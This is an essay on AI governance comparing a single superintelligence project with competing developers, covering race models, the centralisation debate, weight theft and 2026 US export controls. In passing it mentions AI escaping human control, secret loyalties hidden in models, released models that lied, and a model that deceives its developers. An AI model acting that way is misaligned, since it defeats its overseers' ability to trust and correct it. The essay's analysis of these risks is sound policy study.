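# Who should build superintelligence: designs for a single project and for competing developers

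## What has to be governed, and who is building it now

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far surpasses the best humans in practically every cognitive field. No one has publicly shown such a system, but several companies are trying to build one. Writers on AI governance disagree about whether these companies should be the ones to do it, who should own the effort, who should make its decisions, and whether the world should have one effort or several. Some would leave the work to competing companies, under supervision. Others would give it to a national government, an international laboratory, a consortium of states that vote in proportion to what they invest, or companies in which people everywhere could own shares. Still others would prohibit the work for now and allow a joint project later.

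### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though definitions differ on how well it must do it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung require AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, which is harder than matching an ordinary worker. They also note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. In the United States, an executive order tells the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), so the official term also covers ordinary AI such as a chatbot that answers tax questions.

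The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. AI that can do AI research helps to build better AI, which is then better at the research, and the very rapid progress that could result is known as an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues see what is arguably an early stage of this loop in the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement, production and adoption. The speed matters because if the step takes months, nobody will have time to found an institution during it.

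Alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what its developers intend, even when they cannot check its work. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called the safety of a superintelligence an open research question, and it still is.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Training compute is the amount of computation used to produce the weights, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It interests regulators because large stocks of chips and large electricity bills are easier to observe than ideas, so a rule can apply to any training run above a compute threshold. Such thresholds become outdated. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the cost of the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every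 two years. To the extent that better algorithms cause the fall, a system that once needed more compute than the threshold will later need less.

### The frontier in December 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier in the United States as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models. China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The food-delivery company Meituan joined them in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul observes that China has no single point of failure, which is a problem for any plan that relies on an agreement among a few chief executives.

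Most estimates put Chinese developers about half a year behind American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. The lag is this short partly because Chinese laboratories can learn from American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if they could not. In late November, Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might reach nine months.

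El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, argues instead that China is closing the gap fast. Its main evidence is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which in July practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. The investigators also had seven models build a fictional online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully, and the work cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. This test is good evidence about price but weak evidence about how close Chinese models are to the frontier, since a task that most models complete cannot rank them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models months behind, regardless of the headlines.

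No government project or international body is publicly known to be developing AI at the frontier, though a classified programme would not appear in such a count. The closest exception is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory launched on 2 December 2026 by Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission. According to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), private partners have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train AI. About 11,400 such chips running day and night would supply that much. EFAI is for now still a project for a laboratory, as Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team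 up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations.

Other public efforts are smaller or have other aims. Britain plans a state-backed laboratory for fundamental research with £40 million over six years, according to The News International's *UK launches £40M frontier AI lab to strengthen tech independence*. CERN, the international physics centre in Europe, will develop an AI model with a French company, but it is a specialised model for particle collisions, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. The American "Super Intelligence Force" is a task force rather than a national laboratory, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Governments have so far gained influence over frontier AI by other routes. Kalash (2026), in *Is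 the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and export controls, and argues that this gradual form of nationalisation has already begun.

### Where the idea of a joint project came from

Proposals to pool the work are older than OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that collaboration between rival projects would reduce haste, leave more room for safety work, lower the danger of violent conflict and spread the gains more evenly. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that major governments might set up a project that many current efforts would join. As an alternative, they suggested an agreed limit on how much frontier capability could grow each year. In the same year, Ho and colleagues described four kinds of international institution,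 only one of which, a "Frontier AI Collaborative", might develop frontier AI itself. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a national programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. These texts give little detail on how a project would be run. Since 2024 other proposals have begun to specify ownership shares, voting rules and conditions under which work must stop.

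### Governing a project and regulating a product

Product regulation sets conditions on what a company sells or releases, such as tests before launch, liability for damage, and withdrawal if the product proves dangerous. Project governance determines who owns the effort, who decides what it trains and how fast, and who may stop it. The two overlap, and a company can be subject to both.

ChinaTalk's analysis of an American slowdown distinguishes limits on a developer's inputs and methods, such as its compute or its use of AI to automate research, from a rule that makes developers hold finished models back for testing. Only the limits on inputs and methods slow the growth of capability. If a regulator holds a model back for six months, the company can still use it internally to help train its successor. By the time the regulator approves the first model, the company may have a stronger one,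 and the testing rule does not settle who controls it.

With most technologies this would be tolerable, because a government can later fine a company, recall its goods or break it up. Those remedies work only if the government is still the stronger party. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes scenarios in which the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, gains a decisive strategic advantage and could determine the whole future. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about states, arguing that a decisive lead could turn a world without a ruler into a hierarchy.

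People disagree about whether any lead would last. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence, and that others think espionage would make any advantage brief. The present gap of half a year seems to support those who doubt a lead would last, though rivals can now study one another's released models, and a project that released nothing would be harder to follow. Even a moderate chance of a lasting lead is enough reason to govern projects, because nobody could impose controls on the winner later if they were not already in place.

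OpenAI's 2023 text separated the two kinds of rule by a threshold of capability or compute. Above it, an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Below it, companies and open-source groups could develop models without licences or audits of that kind.

### Four choices in every design

Every proposal has to specify whether to allow one project, several or, for a period, none. Any limit also has to be enforced against those who would start another project, and proposals usually suggest doing this by monitoring chips and energy. The central dispute in this literature is how the number of projects affects racing and the concentration of power.

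Every proposal also has to name the owners. They may be private shareholders, one state, several states or a mixture, as with EFAI's public computing time and private money. Ownership brings a claim on the profits but not necessarily control. Kalash, for example, discusses small non-voting public stakes in AI companies, which would give citizens income but no control.

A project's rules for making decisions are therefore a separate matter. They set who votes, on which questions, by what majority, and who can order a halt. Someone with no shares can hold the power to halt. In June 2026, for example, the American government used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5, then the leading model, for some weeks.

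The same episode bears on the remaining choice, how a design treats everyone outside. It can promise them access, a share of the income, a vote or protection from the project's power, or nothing. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, points out that America's allies lost access to the model because of a domestic security decision that had nothing to do with them. Leicht thinks that if frontier systems prove decisive and American supply stays unreliable, a reasonable country will conclude that it needs its own, however expensive. If so, a design that neglects outsiders also makes its own limit on the number of projects harder to maintain.

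### Five criteria

Bostrom and colleagues offer a way to judge such designs without first agreeing on an ethical theory. They ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change the weight that people already give to various aims. If someone gives an aim the weight *X* today, and *Y* stands for the new circumstances, the question is what the adjusted weight *f<sub>Y</sub>*(*X*) should be. Where the adjustment points the same way for many starting positions, it yields a desideratum, a quality that most parties have reason to want more than usual. They derive twelve, under four headings:

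- **Efficiency:** expeditious progress, AI safety, drastic stabilising measures if catastrophe would otherwise follow, and the avoidance of turbulence.
- **Allocation:** some benefit for everyone exposed to the risk, generosity where it costs a minute fraction of resources, and continuity in the distribution of wealth and power.
- **Population:** no mistreatment of sentient digital minds, and coordinated choices about creating new beings.
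- **Process:** wisdom and technical understanding, speed and decisiveness, and adaptable rules.

The list is better suited to whole civilisations than to projects. Five criteria matter most for comparing projects, and four of them clearly derive from the list.

**Safety** here means that a project has the time, means and incentive to find out whether its system is dangerous and to act on the answer. Bostrom and colleagues call for alignment techniques that work without excessive cost or delay, and for conditions that encourage developers to use them. A race damages those conditions because developers invest less in safety research, accept fewer delays for testing, and avoid control methods that consume computation or weaken performance.

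**Power concentration** occurs when a small group gains control over others and ordinary political and economic checks no longer limit that control. Bostrom and colleagues argue that even self-interested people have reason to fear it, because nobody yet knows who will come out ahead, and most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They also note that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without wider support. Yet stabilisation, one of their desiderata, may require an actor strong enough to suppress a dangerous technology worldwide. This aim conflicts with preventing power concentration, and the paper does not settle how much of one to give up for the other. Much of the disagreement between the designs is about that trade-off.

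**Security against theft** is not one of the twelve. The closest the paper comes is mentioning the suppression of dangerous technology under stabilisation. Theft deserves separate treatment because a thief who takes the weights need not keep the original developer's precautions, and because a project that loses its lead also loses the time it planned to spend on testing. ChinaTalk lists spies stealing secrets or weights among the ways Chinese developers could keep up. Openness raises a related problem. Most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, and EFAI promises open science, a policy it would have to reconsider if it reached the frontier.

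**Legitimacy** depends on whether the people a project affects have reason to accept its authority. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but still bears her share of the risk. They argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefit. A sufficiently advanced system might persuade almost anyone of almost anything, so consent obtained with its help would be weak evidence of legitimacy. A project should therefore seek its mandate before it has such a system.

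**The chance of adoption in time** looks low for many attractive designs. Bostrom and colleagues want either institutions that can impose global arrangements much faster than states normally negotiate and ratify treaties, or a way to slow development until ordinary diplomacy catches up. EFAI shows roughly how fast states normally move. In January, Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported on what appears to be the same initiative, which its backers had announced in November 2025 and planned to launch in late March. It launched in December, and work should begin in the spring of 2027. A group of friendly states will thus have taken about a year and a half to open a laboratory that restricts nobody else. A treaty between the United States and China would require far more of both. Designs that can begin in parts have an advantage here.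 Under OpenAI's 2023 proposal, companies could voluntarily adopt some of the future agency's requirements, and individual countries could then enforce them before any international body existed.

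## What changes when several projects become one

The oldest argument for having fewer projects is that competition makes each one hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this argument into a small mathematical model, and recent writers on AI races still define their models by how they differ from it. The model gives a clear reason to merge projects, but it leaves out most of the reasons people have for keeping them separate.

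### A race between two teams

Several teams compete to build the first AI of transformative power. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

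Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by some gap. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing, so it has to work out when the laggard would try to overtake. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the laggard stays behind, the laggard gets a rival's success with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the laggard has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − gap. It then succeeds with a probability of about *s* − gap, and its own success is worth 1. Staying behind is at least as good for the laggard when

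*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − gap, which simplifies to *s* ≤ gap/*e*.

The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as gap/*e*, with a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would gain by taking more risk and winning.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses *s* = 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. The laggard is then indifferent between staying behind, which is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and overtaking, which is also worth 0.2 because it would mean cutting its own safety to 0.2. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can raise *s* to 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the gap. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula and suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects.

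### More teams, and better informed ones

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. A large µ means skill matters more than risk-taking, because dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, whatever µ is. With more teams, the two highest capabilities tend to be closer together. The expected gap between them is µ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams. With µ = 1, that is a third for two teams and a sixth for five.

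To get the overall risk, one averages 1 − gap/*e* over all possible gaps, counting the risk as zero wherever the gap is larger than *e*. For µ ≥ *e* the result is

1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ<sup>*n*</sup>),

which agrees with the paper's formula. At µ = 1 it gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23% | 45% |
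| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |

Going from five teams to two helps about as much here as halving the enmity.

The paper's more surprising finding is that, in its model, teams are always safest when none knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, but the cut also adds a risk of ε/*n*. The two effects balance at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*). With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, this gives complete safety and no risk. The risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. The abstract's summary, that danger rises the more teams know, is therefore too simple. Full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later.

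Partial knowledge also produces the one exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. The paper still recommends merging teams, because splitting them would help only in very specific situations.

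Later models suggest that the finding on information is fragile. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that when rivals' capabilities are revealed, states compete less if they turn out to be far apart and harder if they turn out to be close. The original model also assumes that the race happens only once. When rivals can observe and respond to each other over time, secrecy can do harm. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

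The rule that a larger gap between competitors is safer has exceptions. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology until it catches up, which fits the rule. Between bitter enemies, however, the shared risk can fall as the laggard catches up. The results also depend on the assumption that the best score always wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead assumes that the probability of victory rises smoothly with the lead, and argues that self-interest could then move countries towards a moratorium.

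### One owner or one speed limit

Gan's own model is the newest of these, and it treats speed as the thing that laboratories choose. Each decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Delay usually lowers the danger, since safety research accumulates month by month, and a laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. With *N* laboratories the minimum is

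*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly rate at which laboratories discount later profits, κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning the market, and π is the part of the industry's value that goes only to the winner. The first term grows with *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds for everyone, and the second grows because each laboratory has more rivals to take π from.

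In Gan's worked example, two racing laboratories run a 53% risk of catastrophe, three run 75%, and four or five run 81%. A common rule that sets one speed for all three laboratories cuts the risk from 75% to 6%. Gan takes the 75% as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule cuts it to 3.8%.

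With *N* = 1, the formula reduces to *r*, which is also the minimum under a common rule. In this model, merging the laboratories is therefore as safe as binding them all to one speed limit. The argument from racing supports making a single decision about speed, which can be done with or without a single owner.

The limit has to bind everyone. If only one of three laboratories slows to the safe speed, the industry gets 27% of the benefit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race. The rule also has to allow enough time. If it can delay the result by no more than a year, it cuts the risk only from 75% to 47%, and a foreign competitor close behind would impose a similar deadline.

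### What the race leaves out

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lone team has no competitors, so it chooses complete safety and never causes a disaster. This result assumes that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough. But nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so a lone team could take every precaution it knew of and still fail.

The model has no regulator that could set a minimum for *s* and no customers who prefer the safer product. It also ends when someone wins safely. It includes how much rivals dislike the outcome (*e*) but not the people outside the race, so it leaves out what they lose if the winner then dominates them.

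The omission of borders changes the results most. Suppose two American laboratories have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.85, a Chinese one has 0.7, and enmity is 0.5 between all of them. The gap between the top two is 0.05, so the leader chooses *s* = 0.1 and the risk is 90%. If the Americans merge and keep the better capability, the gap to the next team becomes 0.2 and the risk falls to 60%. But if China responds by pooling its own efforts and reaches 0.8, and the contest between two national projects raises enmity to 1, then *s* = 0.1/1 and the risk is 90% again. These numbers are invented, and a milder response would preserve part of the reduction in risk. Still, estimating the effect of a merger at home requires a view on what happens abroad.

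### Racing at home and with China

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what the race models omit. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote it as a rough research note, and readers debated it at length in the comments on a forum copy posted under the same title. They define centralising as either merging all existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. They treat "Western" as nearly the same as American, which still matches frontier AI development in 2026.

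A single project would have no Western competitor and so less reason to rush. Forethought thinks this benefit might be smaller than it looks, because teams within one project can race each other and regulation could slow several projects without merging them. Competition can also encourage safety by giving companies a reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

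Little has happened since to support the hope that competition rewards care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. It also says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work over the long term is limited. In the forum discussion, a critic said that several companies had released models that plainly lied, and that customers had used them anyway because they were more capable. A co-author of the note agreed and had become more worried about races, but still thought that two projects were probably better than one, and that two were probably better than six. By that standard, the United States already has too many projects, with three leading companies and several others behind them.

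The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Forethought reasons that a country with a larger lead has less need to hurry and more time to stop at the critical point, between human-level AI and superintelligence. Pooling all Western chips might therefore reduce racing by speeding up the American effort and widening its lead. This holds only if the winner takes nearly everything, governments act rationally, and they judge the size of the lead correctly. China might also centralise, perhaps more efficiently. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China could become more likely to try to slow it down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. A government that justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, however large its lead.

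Pooling chips might not extend the United States' lead over China by much, since the United States already has far more computing power and is only slightly ahead. However, several companies share that computing power, and a single project could concentrate it. A merged project might gain more time by releasing less, because Chinese laboratories keep up partly by learning from American work. But releasing less would deprive everyone else of the technology, which would make the concentration of power worse.

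Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it. If they are right, announcing a national merger would risk pushing China into a race. If China is already doing all it can, the announcement would do little harm, and this argument against centralising is much weaker.

### How a merger concentrates power

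Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power, and describes three ways it would do so. The first is by removing rivals. The surviving project would have more resources than any one of several projects. It would also lose the outsiders best placed to check on it, since competitors have the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. And it would no longer have to compete by showing that its systems serve the public rather than their developers.

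A single project could also reduce access to AI. Competing companies have to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. A monopolist could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the best for itself. One commenter objected that most capabilities spread anyway and that people can wait a few years. The authors replied that they were worried about one group having the most capable systems during those years and using the time to make its advantage permanent, rather than about the delay itself. This reply is convincing if progress is fast, but in a slow transition, a few years without the best model would matter much less.

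A single project would also be more closely integrated with the American government. Any frontier project will work with the government, but a president has limited attention, and one project would get more of it than each of several would. The project would gain access to resources other than AI, and the project and the government, which might have restrained each other, would become less independent. Forethought concludes that these changes raise the risk of a coup, partly because having fewer outside experts would make it easier to hide secret loyalties in the project's models.

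Part of the objection holds even if nobody abuses power. If one organisation could overrule everybody else, they could act only with its permission, even if it always treated them well. Philosophers in the republican tradition count this dependence as a loss of freedom, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. The objection is also practical, because most institutions behave tolerably only while they need customers, allies and a good reputation. If an organisation could do without these, nothing but its own intentions would make it behave well.

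A government could design a single project to reduce these dangers. It could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. Forethought thinks such rules would help, but less than competition would. Those in charge can change a policy that requires a monopolist to sell its models, whereas a company with rivals has to sell its models to stay in business.

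Forethought also mentions a case in which centralising would leave power less concentrated in the world as a whole. This would happen if several American projects would have left China far behind and let the United States dominate, but merging them slowed the United States enough for China to keep up. Forethought gives this possibility little weight because it requires so many things to go a particular way.

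### Fewer targets, stronger attackers

A merger would leave fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also bring more money and closer help from the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites research by the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights.

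The same merger would make the target more valuable. Forethought expects China to try harder and start earlier, which would leave less time to build defences. A larger project would also be harder to secure, because every employee and building is a possible way in. In an example Forethought gave in the discussion, three laboratories with 100 employees each become a national project with 1,000, since a government that centralises to win would probably also spend far more.

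*Should there be just one western AGI project* includes a commenter's argument that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Suppose thieves have a 50% chance of success against a single project. Against three separate projects, they might have only a 33% chance against each, because they must divide their effort, but the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. These numbers are made up, and the calculation assumes that one theft is as bad as another, but a thief who wants the technology needs only one copy.

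The other objection was that a merged project should be compared with separate ones at the same level of capability. A merged project might attract more attacks because it is further ahead, and that effect of speed should be assessed on its own. The authors accepted part of this but still expected stronger attacks at equal capability, because China would take a merger as a sign that the United States considered AGI decisive.

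They answered the weakest-link argument by saying that each project only has to be secure enough. They expected the government to be able to bring two to five projects up to level four, and perhaps level five, on a five-level scale of protection. If this is right, security is a reason to have few projects but not to have only one. This is a prediction, though, and they say they are not experts in the field. They also think centralising would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and would have the strongest motive.

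### The verdict, and the case against it

Forethought calls the overall effect very unclear. Its best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power to an extreme degree and Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably contain that power. It does not think the benefits make up for this. It thinks a merger would probably intensify the race with China, would not make an American victory much more likely, and would replace a situation that government could improve through regulation and help with security.

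The guess depends on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their readers do. A commenter pointed out that concentration of power among people matters only if people keep control of the AI. Someone who thinks they will probably lose control should care most about the safety of whichever project builds superintelligence first, and much less about who would own it if it stayed under control. Hadshar and Davidson replied that even then, a merger might make things worse by intensifying the race with China.

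The most developed argument for centralising in *Should there be just one western AGI project* is that building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems, so each further project adds another chance of drawing a misaligned one. If every project had an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance of at least one would be 14% with three projects and 23% with five. The risk would rise with the number of projects even if nobody hurried. The commenter added that people die easily and give in to threats, so an aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one may not be able to protect them.

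The calculation overstates the difference between one project and several. Developers use similar methods, so if one project's system is misaligned, the others probably are too, and each extra project then adds less risk. A single project also takes the risk again every time it trains a stronger model. The premise about defence is more important. A co-author of the note replied that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment. One responsible laboratory could find a method and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that seeks power. In the co-author's example, five projects of which two have solved alignment are better than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it.

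The same author conceded that this might easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design world-ending weapons. So the two sides disagree less about superintelligence than their conclusions suggest. Having several projects is better while their mistakes are survivable and others can learn from them, but the urn argument is stronger once a single failure could be final.

A single project is also easier to stop than many, as Forethought accepts, because fewer people have to agree. Its researchers could study a warning sign before going on, without falling behind a competitor. Another commenter thought that centralising would greatly slow progress anyway. The commenter considered the Manhattan Project a poor counterexample because almost nobody in the West was working on a bomb before it, so it didn't merge existing projects. Fusion research, by the commenter's account, had many projects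 in the 1960s and slowed drastically after the money went to one design. Others doubted that history, since the materials and electronics that fusion needed came much later. If the commenter is right that centralising slows progress, people who want more time should count that as a benefit. Forethought disagreed, because a clumsy organisation is slower at safety work too.

The usual reply to all these arguments is that the projects could stay separate under regulation, with a central body requiring approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. The first commenter expected such rules either to fail or to be so intrusive that they amounted to centralisation. The authors distinguish regulation from centralisation. They call a project centralised only if nobody else does pre-training, the long first stage of training that produces a general model. Several projects under strict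 rules would still have separate owners, none with sole control of the technology. Gan's formula supports this distinction, since it shows that one binding speed limit can have the same effect as a merger. But no such limit exists, and the authors list the failure of regulation as one way they could be wrong. The practical comparison is between a well-run merger and well-regulated competition, or between bad versions of each, and both good versions need a competent government.

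Some advocates consider the debate pointless because they think centralisation will happen anyway. They expect training to become too expensive for more than one project, or the leader to pull away once AI does the research, or the state to take over for national security. Forethought has an answer to each. A second project can still pay for itself if revenues are more than twice the cost of training. The government could force a leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. And a state can control companies through contracts without owning them. These answers show that one project is not inevitable, but the measures to restrain a leader would have to be in place before it pulled away.

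### One project that trains, many companies that sell

A hybrid design is meant to provide the safety of a single project without its power. In the version described in *Should there be just one western AGI project*, one organisation does all the pre-training and tests the results for catastrophic risks. It may also do any further training those tasks require, including training AI agents to help with its own research, but nothing else. More than five private companies then adapt the models, build products, check them for the risks of particular uses, and compete to sell access.

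Western developers would not race each other to train larger models, because only one could do so legally. The project could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying, and it would have no products it could use to favour its own interests. Ordinary users could still choose between suppliers. This idea answers Forethought's main objection more directly than any other in the debate.

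This design leaves the race with China unchanged. The project would also have the strongest models, and agents able to improve them, before anyone else. The restrictions limit how it may use that capability but don't remove it, so someone has to notice if the project breaks them. Technical checks on its computers might help. The companies would also depend on the project. If they received the weights, thieves would have half a dozen new places to steal them from. If they could adapt the models only on the project's own machines, the weights would be safer, but whoever ran the project could cut off a company, or a whole country, at will.

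The line around pre-training has also become harder to draw since 2024. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works. Companies that adapted the project's models could race each other at that stage and produce capabilities the project had never tested. A regulator could move later training into the project too, but the more it moved, the less would be left for companies to compete over, and the closer the arrangement would come to an ordinary monopoly.

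## Several competing companies under government supervision

In Gan's model, a speed limit that binds every laboratory makes them as safe as a merger would, while keeping them separate. The United States in 2026 comes closest to testing this idea. Between June and October the Trump administration issued an executive order, forced two models off the market, signed a pact with six companies and set up a task force. It has not limited how fast any company may make its models more capable, although by September the heads of several companies had said they wanted a slower pace.

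### Early access under the June order

Federal evaluators were testing frontier models before June. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), expanded its agreements with developers in May. According to NIST (2026), developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets evaluators measure capabilities that safeguards might block.

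Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Donald Trump signed on 2 June, added a procedure for giving the government early access to AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The period ends when the first partners get the model, so the public may wait longer, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

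The procedure covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was poor at breaking into networks but good at deceiving its developers. It also delays only the model's release and does not restrict the developer's internal work.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and kept it secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy. Companies that do not know the threshold cannot tell whether their next model will cross it.

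Making the framework compulsory would probably require a new law. The legal journal Just Security points out that the order invokes no statute that would allow licensing, and predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose licensing without one.

### Nineteen days of export controls

The government soon found an existing law that had much the same effect. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. But Anthropic suspended both models entirely to comply (Fortune, 2026), presumably because it could not reliably identify its users' nationalities. Access returned on 1 July.

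The public evidence for the decision was thin. According to the Cato Institute (2026), Anthropic claimed it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. The government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and provided no report of an expert evaluation. Cato adds that the industry could not reasonably have expected the controls, since the White House had not previously considered using export controls for this purpose.

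Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI cooperated but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

The libertarian Cato Institute calls the result a licensing system in disguise. The progressive Center for American Progress reaches the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, as does the Foundation for American Innovation, from the technology-friendly right, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The description is probably right, since institutes with such different politics agree on it.

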